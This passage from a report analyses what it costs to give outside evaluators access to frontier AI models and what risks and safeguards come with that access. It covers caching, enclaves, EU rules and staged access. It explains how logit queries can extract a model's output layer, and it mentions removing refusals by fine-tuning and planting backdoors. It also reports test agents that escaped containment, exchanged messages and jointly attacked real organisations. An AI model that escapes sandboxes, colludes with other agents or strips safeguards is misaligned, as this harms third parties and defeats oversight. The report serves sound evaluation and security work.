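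### What caching changes

The $8,000 figure doesn't account for caching, which can change it a great deal. At each step of a task, the software normally sends the model the whole transcript so far. If a run has 20 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens, the input is 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. The whole run uses about 1.05 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 are new.

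With caching, the developer stores text the model has already processed and charges much less when the customer sends it again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for repeated text on Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the normal price. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's rate card lists a 25% surcharge for storing new text short-term. If the same surcharge applies to Opus 5.5, a run costs about $1.70 and the whole test about $2,700.

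Caching matters even more for long tasks. A run with 200 steps of the same size would read about 100 million tokens, because each step rereads a longer transcript. Without caching, 1,600 such runs would cost about $660,000, far more than the $80,000 that a simple tenfold increase would give. With caching, they would cost about $56,000 at best, because stored text expires and the team may have to pay full price again if a tool takes too long to finish.

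Anthropic also charges half price for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers. This works well for large sets of separate questions but poorly for agents, which need the answer to one step before they can start the next. A team that needs the processing to stay inside the United States pays 10% more.

### When the interface gets in the way

Low rate limits can make a test impossible even for a team that can pay for it. The 1,600 runs use 1.68 billion tokens. If the developer allowed 100,000 tokens a minute, the test would take almost twelve days running nonstop, while the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

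Brundage and colleagues list other obstacles that waste money and staff time. Very large, slow models can cause the developer's servers to time out, and a new reasoning setting can break working software. For example, TecAdmin notes that Claude Fable 5.2 customers can't turn reasoning off, that forcing the model to use a particular tool returns an error, and that Anthropic advises leaving out the temperature setting. An evaluator whose software relied on any of these options has to rewrite it, then check that the new results are still comparable with the old ones.

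If a developer changes the model during a test, the evaluator may average the results of two different models. Brundage and colleagues say outsiders have little ability to tell when this happens. They mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks APIs for changes in a model's "fingerprint". A team can do something similar by sending a fixed set of short prompts before, during and after the main test and comparing the answers. This costs very little, but it may miss small changes, and the team still loses any money it has already spent testing the wrong model.

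The test tasks may cost far more than the tokens. If a specialist needs a day to write and check each of the 200 tasks, and a day costs $500, the set costs $100,000. The team can reuse it on many models, as long as the answers stay out of their training data. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data, and without that guarantee a single test could spoil the whole set.

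### What real evaluations have cost

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published unusually detailed costs. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test built from 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step, so mathematicians do not have to mark the answers. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A full run can therefore cost at most $20,400, and GPT-6 Astra's run cost roughly $20,000. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models tested solved none.

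Epoch then made further attempts with a pre-release version of Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Astra solved five problems at least once, and all attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, and less than $5,400 together. Almost all the money was spent on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved.

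A budget based on the price of a success would have been far too small, because nobody knew beforehand which attempts would work. Companies' own figures can be misleading in the same way. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical results but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. He also reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens searching for weaknesses in cryptography.

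The spending limit also affected what Epoch's test could find. Every solution to three of the five problems cost more than $300, so the standard run could not have found those solutions. Similarly, in a test for dangerous abilities, a team that can afford $300 a task may report that a model failed at something an attacker with more money could get it to do. Evaluators should therefore publish the spending limit next to the result. Reported failures also go out of date quickly. By the end of October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

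Evaluating the newest models can become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks of science questions, competition mathematics and software repair from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of three to eighteen. Newer models were often larger and wrote much longer chains of thought, which more than offset the savings.

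Evaluators of frontier models face the rising cost because their job is to test the newest models. If the trend continued, an $8,000 test would cost between $24,000 and $144,000 a year later. That range is very uncertain because the study includes only seven record-setting models for the science questions and five for each of the other benchmarks, and its data end before the price cuts of 2026. OpenAI also says its November models write fewer tokens than the ones they replaced.

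An evaluator whose budget stays the same may underestimate how fast models are improving. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science questions rose only about half as fast when they held the cost of the test constant, though the difference was much smaller for mathematics and software. They add that high costs make independent benchmarking unaffordable for academics and have led to the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which can afford to test many models but publish only part of what they learn.

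### Data and engineers for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can take little compute. The tampering attacks that recovered supposedly deleted biology knowledge used no more than 128 examples. At 1,000 tokens each, 128 examples would come to 128,000 tokens per pass, about an eighth of the tokens in one run of the cyber test.

Most of the expense comes before and after the training. Someone has to write or find the examples, and for a dangerous subject that person needs to know the field. Brundage and colleagues point out that in biosecurity even the test questions and answer keys may contain information that is unsafe to publish widely, so the team also needs somewhere secure to keep them. The team then has to test each altered model again. Running the $8,000 test on ten versions with different data or settings costs $80,000, if the developer charges the normal price for using them.

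The team also needs an engineer who can tell whether the training worked. If a fine-tuned model still fails, it may lack the ability, or the engineer may have chosen a poor learning rate or formatted the examples badly. One check is to use the same procedure to restore harmless knowledge that the model is known to have suppressed. That takes another dataset and more runs, so a team with three days may have to skip it.

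### Weights are not much use without machines

To use a copy of the weights, a team must fit them into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised processors that run large models. Take a model with one trillion parameters, which is another word for weights, stored at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB per accelerator = 12.5, so at least 13 accelerators

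Thirteen accelerators hold 1,040 GB, which leaves only 40 GB for everything else, including working memory for the text the model is processing. The working memory needed grows with the length of the text and the number of runs in progress. Servers often hold eight accelerators, so a team would probably start with two servers, which together have 1,280 GB.

The weights alone need 25 accelerators when stored at two bytes per parameter, and seven at half a byte. But compressing them that far can change how the model behaves, and the team would no longer be testing quite the same model that the public uses.

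Ordinary training needs far more memory than running the model, because the software also keeps a gradient and several running averages for each parameter. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 GB for this model, which would fill 200 accelerators. Engineers can avoid most of this extra memory by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but this limits which training experiments the team can do.

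Renting sixteen accelerators around the clock for four weeks means paying for 10,752 accelerator-hours, or about $32,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, excluding salaries. The team pays for the machines even while it is fixing its software. A developer spreads its hardware costs over many customers, so an evaluator that needs the machines only occasionally will usually pay less through an API. White-box access on the developer's servers also avoids the rental cost if the developer doesn't charge for machine time.

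Reading a model's internals also takes a lot of storage. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, saving all of them takes 2 MB per token, or 200 GB for a transcript of 100,000 tokens. Saving one layer for the same transcript takes 2 GB. The lie-detection experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* got almost all the benefit of hidden layers from the one nearest the output, so a team with a similar task could keep only that layer, use 99% less storage, and lose very little of that benefit.

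The lie-detection probes had at most 30,000 parameters, few enough to train on an ordinary laptop. Producing the activations took much more computing, because it required running language models of up to 72 billion parameters. For a frontier model, the evaluator would probably have to rely on the developer to produce the activations. It would probably spend its own money on an interpretability specialist who can choose good examples and spot a probe that has learned the wrong thing.

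### Confidential material

When material is too sensitive to send out, evaluators may have to work at the company's offices or on monitored, company-issued computers. Brundage and colleagues recommend both arrangements for some kinds of information. These arrangements spare a small team from building its own secure site, but its staff have to travel and may be unable to use their usual software or consult colleagues who haven't signed the same agreement.

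A team that wants to hold such material itself needs locked premises, separate computers and someone to manage them, and it pays for these even between audits. The rules can also limit who may do the work. Export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some information, and Brundage and colleagues expect that audits at their highest assurance level may require security clearances. These restrictions could prevent an evaluator from using a qualified virologist already on its staff.

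Auditors also face legal risk. They usually have far less money than the companies they examine, and a company could sue over a report that hurt its sales or share price, even if the auditor acted in good faith. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore sensibly turn down work on the riskiest systems.

Brundage and colleagues also give rough prices for whole audits, which they call very uncertain. An audit at their lowest level, lasting a few weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next level might cost $1 million or more, and the top two, which require continuous access, might cost several million dollars a year. At the lowest level, the $8,000 test would account for less than 3% of the total, and the $80,000 version for 13% to 27%. Most of the rest presumably pays for people. Automation may lower these prices, but Brundage and colleagues think auditors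 may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow, which could cancel the saving.

### What credits and grants pay for

API credits, which customers spend in place of money, can help a team start testing but may not cover a full test. According to Libnanews, Anthropic includes $100 of API credits a month with its $100 Max subscription and $200 a month with its $200 Ultra subscription. Subscribers have to activate the credits, and any they don't use expire at the end of the monthly cycle. The credits don't cover Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or use of its models through partner companies.

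At $5 a run, $200 pays for 40 runs, enough to try five of the 200 tasks eight times each. Paying for the whole test this way would take 40 months, by which time Anthropic would probably have replaced the model. Anthropic designed these credits for subscribers in general, and they suit a student who is learning to write evaluations or a team that is checking its software before a larger run. Google's free tier for Gemini 4 Hydrogen could serve the same purposes. Larger credits would pay for more tests, but a team that depends on credits from the company it is testing has a conflict of interest.

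Foundation grants can pay for work that API credits don't cover, such as the experts' time needed to build a benchmark. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project on open problems, a benchmark of unsolved questions in mathematics.

But a benchmark still costs money to run after the grant for building it is spent. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models. Running the 1,600-run test on just Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon would have cost about $36,000 at that month's prices, after Google's introductory discount on Carbon. A one-off grant for those tests would not cover the next round of releases or the engineers' pay in between.

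Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund a programme of research and pilot audits to make their two highest assurance levels practical. The programme would pay for new methods and secure tools, which a single audit client has little reason to buy for everyone else. The routine audits that follow would still need a regular source of income from the companies under audit, their customers or the state.

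## What can go wrong at each level, and which safeguards help?

Access that helps an evaluator could also help a thief, a rival company or a criminal who has stolen the evaluator's password. Developers cite these dangers when they limit outside testing. Researchers have demonstrated some of them, others have happened to AI companies in cases that didn't involve evaluators, and several are still hypothetical.

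### Copying a model through its outputs

Even black-box access lets someone copy part of a model's ability. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts and trains another model to reproduce the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues note that the allegation concerned abuse of the API rather than illegal access.

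An evaluator's ordinary transcripts add little to this risk, because any paying customer can collect the same material. Raw chains of thought are more sensitive, because a rival could train on reasoning that customers never see. The 1,600-run cyber test would give the evaluator 80 million output tokens, many of them reasoning. Hurel and colleagues recommend rules for storing and deleting such transcripts and a contractual ban on collecting them for distillation.

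Log-probabilities can also reveal part of a model's architecture. In its last step before the softmax, the model multiplies a list of d activations, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W · h

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the model's width, d, is 4,000. Each prompt then produces 100,000 logits, all determined by only 4,000 numbers. Someone who collects the logits from enough varied prompts will find that, after the first 4,000 sets, every new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this starts is d. The same data reveal the output matrix W, apart from an unknown linear transformation.

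In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and others used API queries to recover the final matrix of two small commercial OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The matrices were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. This was only one layer of each model, far from a working copy. The API showed log-probabilities for only a few tokens, but customers could bring any token into that list by raising its score. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

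Restrictions like these also affect evaluators, who need to look up the probability of any token they choose to measure how likely a rare answer is. The attack collected the same information. A developer could give only vetted evaluators the fuller interface and limit their number of queries, because checking a few hundred rare answers takes far fewer queries than mapping a whole matrix.

### Misuse of a model without refusals

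There is much better evidence of criminals misusing ordinary models than helpful-only ones, although a helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, a criminal used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to automate reconnaissance, the theft of login details and intrusion into networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was an open-weight model whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned it on material about malware. Hurel and colleagues describe both cases but give no example of anyone misusing a helpful-only model obtained through an evaluator.

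This can happen even if the evaluator is honest. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens for a chatbot made by Salesloft and used them to take large amounts of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. A similar theft from a small testing team would give the attacker all the access the team's account had. Hardware security keys make the theft harder, and automatic expiry limits how long a stolen login works.

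An evaluator with fine-tuning access can train away a model's refusals. Hurel and colleagues also warn that someone who can change the weights could plant a backdoor. A backdoor would endanger the public only if the altered copy reached the developer's live service, so the developer can remove most of this risk by keeping evaluators' copies in an isolated system.

### Leaked questions and safeguard details

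Test material can leak in either direction. If a developer's safeguard details get out, attackers learn where the filters are weak. If an evaluator's questions reach the developer's training data, they no longer give a fair test.

Researchers have good evidence that benchmark questions leak. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong signs of leakage in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Questions can leak even when nobody intends to cheat, because an API sends them to the developer in readable form, and a promise not to keep records may fail. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of access have focused on developers' secrets and neglected those of evaluators. It adds that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust unless evaluators have privacy too.

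There is less evidence of leaks in the other direction. Hurel and colleagues mention a contractor that left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models in a folder open to anyone. The contractor was a supplier, not an evaluator, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the contents maliciously.

### Stolen weights and know-how

The closest case to an evaluator leaking a model came in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The case shows how quickly a company can lose control of weights after it sends out copies. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and weak protection, but they don't say who posted the model, so the case isn't evidence that an evaluator stole it.

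Hurel and colleagues attribute no leak in the cases they collected to an evaluator of a closed model. That is only mildly reassuring, because companies disclose few incidents and evaluators have had little to leak. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

Knowledge is harder to contain than files. An evaluator that works for several developers might learn how one filters its training data and pass the method to another, deliberately or not. In 2025 the US Department of Justice charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. That case involved an insider, and the same risk from evaluators remains hypothetical. Hurel and colleagues suggest non-compete clauses on intellectual property. A broad clause could stop an evaluator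 from testing rival models, so the wording would have to restrict only the use of the secrets.

### Tests that reach real organisations

An evaluator can also cause harm without leaking anything. A cyber test gives a model tools and practice targets, often with the model's safeguards turned off. If someone configures the environment wrongly, the model may attack real computers while trying to complete its task.

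On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. An outside firm, Irregular, ran some of the faulty test environments. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks.

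Containment also failed at OpenAI in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack.

The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute is now reviewing how it gives models access to the real world. OpenAI is examining its requirements for outside testers, including when they must stop a test, and Meta plans to publish an account of its own investigation. Researchers told the publication that people largely know how to secure test environments, but cost and competition can discourage them from doing it.

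Responsibility is hard to divide when the developer supplies a model without safeguards and the evaluator supplies the network. Both have reason to check that the test environment is isolated before the model starts, because one wrong setting can repeat the same error in every run of a 1,600-run test. For example, they can run a harmless program in the same environment and confirm that it can't reach an outside address.

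### Keeping the weights with the developer

A developer can allow white-box tests without handing over the model. The evaluator sends a prompt, names the layers it wants to read and specifies any change to the activations. The developer's server runs the model with those changes and returns the activations from those layers. The server can also refuse requests that fall outside the agreed test.

Limiting how much data an evaluator can take away works well for small results but less well for large ones. If the activations from one layer take up 2 GB for a long transcript, 500 transcripts would take up 1,000 GB, as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. A limit high enough to allow that research would also let a thief take the weights. It is safer for the evaluator to train its probe on the developer's machines and take away only the probe and its scores. A probe with 30,000 parameters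 takes up about 60 KB.

On-site work gives the developer more control because its staff can screen visitors, record sessions and block exports, all of which Hurel and colleagues recommend. But a visitor can memorise a model's width or a training method, so the developer still depends on a contract. The developer may also see the evaluator's questions when tests run on its machines, and the evaluator has to trust that it is testing the right model.

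### Computing in a sealed machine

Secure enclaves are meant to protect both parties. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes them as isolated environments that keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only when a computation needs it. The data should stay secret even if an attacker takes over the computer's operating system.

The protection starts with a secret number that the manufacturer burns into each chip. From it the chip derives a private key for signing statements about itself, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let others verify the signatures. Trask and colleagues describe an evaluation that uses this in roughly six steps:

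1. One party rents the machine from a cloud company and starts it with software that both parties trust. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip calculates a hash of each layer of software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the list.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It includes a fresh number in its request, so nobody can answer with an old report.
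4. The developer sends its weights and code in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends its questions and scoring code.
5. The machine runs the code only after both parties approve it.
6. The evaluator receives summary scores, and the parties shut down the enclave.

The parties may want to hide parts of their code as well as their data, which makes step 5 harder. Trask and colleagues let each party black out sections if the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list. These functions can, for example, add arrays of numbers, but they can't send anything over a network. The other party can then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak its data, without seeing that code.

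The privacy group OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran an early trial using only public material. They tested the old model GPT-2 on questions from a biology dataset, and the evaluation took less than two hours (*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, 2025). *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test using confidential material from both sides. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, and the nonprofit MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied private prompts.

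An evaluator still has to trust the chip manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is closed. The design assumes that the manufacturer and the cloud company won't work together against the user. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so an evaluator hiding its questions from Google depended heavily on the manufacturer and on its own check of the software. Anyone can do this check by rebuilding the trusted software above the manufacturer's layer from public source code and comparing the hashes. Trask and colleagues found that the main delays came from legal and code review.

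The pilot protected the prompts and the weights, but it allowed only black-box testing, so the evaluators couldn't study the model's activations. If only summary scores leave an enclave, the evaluator may also miss scoring errors it would have noticed by reading the answers.

### Opening the model inside the enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way to add white-box tests. The design, which it calls "de facto glass-box", has three components: enclave hardware, a standard interface that supplies signals from inside the model without revealing its weights, and a controlled exit that limits what an evaluator could extract. The paper describes three ways to set up the system, each placing trust in different parties.

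A limit on the number of bytes leaving the enclave shows how a formal bound can work. If an evaluator can take out at most B bytes per audit, then k audits can reveal at most k × B bytes, however clever the evaluator is. With a limit of 1 MB, copying 1,000 GB of weights in full would take a million audits:

1,000 GB ÷ 1 MB = 1,000,000

The bound makes it harder to steal the weights but does little to protect smaller secrets. A model's width fits in two bytes, and a description of a valuable training method might fit in a few thousand. Someone could also distil a useful imitation of the model from far less data than the full weights contain. Checks at the exit therefore have to cover the content of what leaves as well as the amount. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for use, but the interface for studying the model still has to be built and tested.

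Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested a similar design by reading activations from GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that encryption added 33% to 38% to running times. They work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave system, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but they also explain the delay. Normally, the software records the instructions for producing a token once, then replays them on the accelerator. Reading activations prevents this, so the main processor must send each instruction separately across an encrypted link.

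Most of the slowdown comes from reading activations rather than from encryption. In their breakdown, a standard job without encryption took 0.445 seconds. Reading activations raised that to 1.567 seconds, and adding encryption raised it to 2.168 seconds, so the secure white-box run took almost five times as long as ordinary use. They expect better software to recover some of that time by slowing down only the layers under study.

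Older enclaves were much less practical for language models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's cloud that cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processing on a general-purpose processor (CPU) and 21.7 times as much as processing on a GPU, the usual accelerator. Its protocol also publishes signed test results in a public registry, where users can check whether the system they are using passed. In any private test, the developer could submit one model and sell another, and this check would help guard against that.

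Few developers have used any of these safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that academics agree secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible. It also reports that existing infrastructure falls short of what engineers could build.

### Questions put to data that nobody reads

Records of how people use a model are also valuable to researchers, but they contain private conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR studied such records without seeing them. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026.

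The researchers wrote questions such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?", and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Anthropic's software grouped similar answers, had Claude describe each group, and dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers received only the descriptions and counts, after Anthropic staff had checked them for privacy and safety.

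Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London tested the privacy protection by trying for two weeks to identify users from the results. The team failed, though it did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. Readers can also infer small groups by subtraction. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration, even if the table leaves it out.

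Accuracy was a bigger problem. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault in all of them, even those that went well. Researchers normally catch such mistakes by reading examples, but the privacy rules forbade this. They could practise on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. But people use Claude differently, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

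The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations. That figure depends on how Claude classified tasks as "consequential", and nobody outside Anthropic can check it against the original conversations. METR was better able to test its own measure. It compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of programmers, and the two correlated.

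The researchers also had to trust Anthropic to run their questions correctly. *Auditor in a box*, a forum post with working code, proposes reducing this dependence by placing an open-source language model in an enclave, where it runs only commands both parties have agreed on. The parties could then check which model read the data and what it did, although the model could still misjudge a conversation.

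### Matching safeguards to risks

Hurel and colleagues used workshops, published research and reported incidents to rate how much each kind of access contributes to eight dangers. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" that it contributes considerably, and "low" that it contributes only a little or indirectly. A dash means they considered the danger not applicable.

| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding its abilities | Altering the model | Bypassing safety controls | Use in real attacks | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Access that stays open too long |
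|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
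| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, don't measure how likely a harm is or how severe it would be. The first row also groups a customer's filtered model with an evaluator's helpful-only model, though the helpful-only model would be worth far more to a thief.

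The main technical safeguards act on different parts of the table:

| Safeguard | Ratings it could reduce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to internals on the developer's servers | Model theft through reading internals | Large exports; the developer can see the tests |
| On-site work with exports blocked | Model theft and accidental exposure | Anything a visitor can remember; the developer can see the tests |
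| Enclave with a controlled exit | Model theft; accidental exposure of internals and evaluation data | Flaws in the chip or software; small secrets in permitted results |
| Summaries of data that nobody reads | Accidental exposure of private data | Errors that researchers can't check |

None of these safeguards does much about the high risk ratings for bypassing safety controls. An enclave would run harmful requests as well as harmless ones, and if the evaluator's prompts are secret, the developer can't watch for misuse. Preventing misuse then depends on vetting the evaluator, limiting the period of access and restricting which answers can leave the enclave. The developer has to decide how much vetting to require before granting each level of access.

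The ratings also leave out harm to bystanders during a test, because Hurel and colleagues focused on people who exploit access and on accidental compromise rather than misbehaviour by the model. An enclave could keep a model's weights safe while the model used a badly configured connection to attack someone else's network.

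## How can access be staged, and who decides when an evaluator moves up?

For most closed models, the developer alone decides when an evaluator gets deeper access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give outsiders non-public access under individually negotiated contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. Hurel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that access decisions "remain ad hoc". An evaluator that tests one model well therefore can't know whether it will get deeper access to the next, or what it would have to show. Under a staged scheme, those conditions would be published in advance.

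### What the existing rules require

The most detailed public rules come from the European Union. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how companies that sign it can meet those duties. Signatories are expected to have independent external evaluators test these models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that companies have to give these evaluators access free of charge.

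The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say which permissions that means. Charnock and colleagues explain that a company can meet the standard in three ways, and they match each to an access level. Best practice, meaning the methods that developers already accept as best for assessing these risks, corresponds to AL1. The state of the art, which goes further, corresponds to AL2, and still more innovative methods correspond to AL3.

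Parts of that reading are inference. For example, the Code requires companies to give outsiders who monitor a model after release the model's chains of thought and the versions of it with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, because the cost and security risk are similar, but a company could dispute this. The researchers also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code.

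The Code is much clearer about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and most kinds of test.

According to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can claim an exemption from external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. Under the second exemption, a company may be able to release a model without any outside test if only a handful of teams qualify and all of them are busy.

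Evaluators published their own standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues report that it also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, the company's own test results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

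SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator that helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for one version of the model as close as possible to the planned release and another without safety filters or safety training. It also says its public reports state which versions it could access and for how long. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information before publication, but they cannot ask it to remove unfavorable results.

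Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor AEF-1 specifies when an evaluator needs a given kind of access. Evaluators therefore have to negotiate with developers over what words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" mean.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models rather than negotiate for it, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure, including the technical means of access and the choice of outside experts, according to the institute's summary in *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

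The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) says that under the Commission's March 2026 draft, these powers covered the weights, the machines that host the model and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission could also make a company turn off any logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. An expert working for the Commission could in principle go straight to white-box tests, without first having to earn that access from the developer.

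### What opens a deeper level

A scheme can grant deeper access because the model is more dangerous, the evaluation question requires it, or the evaluator has earned it.

Basing access on the model's risk directs the most thorough testing to models where a missed fault would do the most harm, and it treats all evaluators alike. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) leans toward this approach, since its principles include proportionality to systemic risk. But someone has to rate the model's risk before the tests meant to measure it, and the developer's own early results will often be the only evidence.

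Risk-based staging also brings the hardest work when evaluators have the least time. New flagship models are the most likely to call for white-box tests, and rival companies often release them close together. One run of flagship releases began on 9 November 2026 and ended on 18 November. If the first and last models had each had 20 business days of outside testing ending just before release, the testing windows would have run from 12 October to 6 November and from 21 October to 17 November, overlapping for 13 business days. A team of five would have had to split up or choose one model.

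When the research question determines the level of access, the evaluator says what it wants to find out and gets the least access that can answer it. For security, Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only the access a test needs and that developers build systems that make it hard to take more. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a two-step process that fits this approach. Companies first assess what a model can do and then how well its safeguards work, and outsiders can help with either step. An evaluator needs a model that doesn't refuse to test capabilities, but to test safeguards it needs them switched on and some knowledge of how they work. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with filter scores and known weaknesses, so that the testers could look for other weaknesses.

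The drawback of narrow requests is that the evaluator has to know what to look for. In the 2025 auditing game, the successful teams used the weights and training data to find an objective that nobody had described to them, so they couldn't have written a narrow request for it. A scheme could allow for this by giving evaluators a few days of open-ended access before they have to specify a question.

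Basing access on an evaluator's record protects secrets better, because the developer has already seen how the team handles confidential material and the team has a reputation to lose. A related program, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and vets cybersecurity researchers before giving them a more permissive model. Hurel and colleagues note that it doesn't cover other kinds of testing.

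Newcomers do badly under this approach because they can't build a record without access. If the developer keeps the record, a report that embarrasses the developer might count against an established team. The record should cover whether a team protected confidential information, stayed within its permissions and corrected its mistakes, but not whether the developer liked the findings.

The table shows how the three approaches might treat the same four requests.

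| Request | By model risk | By question | By record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm wants to run routine refusal tests on a minor update | Black-box | Black-box | White-box |
| Established firm wants to look for unspoken test awareness in a major new model | White-box | White-box | White-box |
| New group wants to know whether a major new model still has suppressed biology knowledge | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
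| New group wants to look for unspoken test awareness in an older, weaker model | Black-box | White-box | Black-box |

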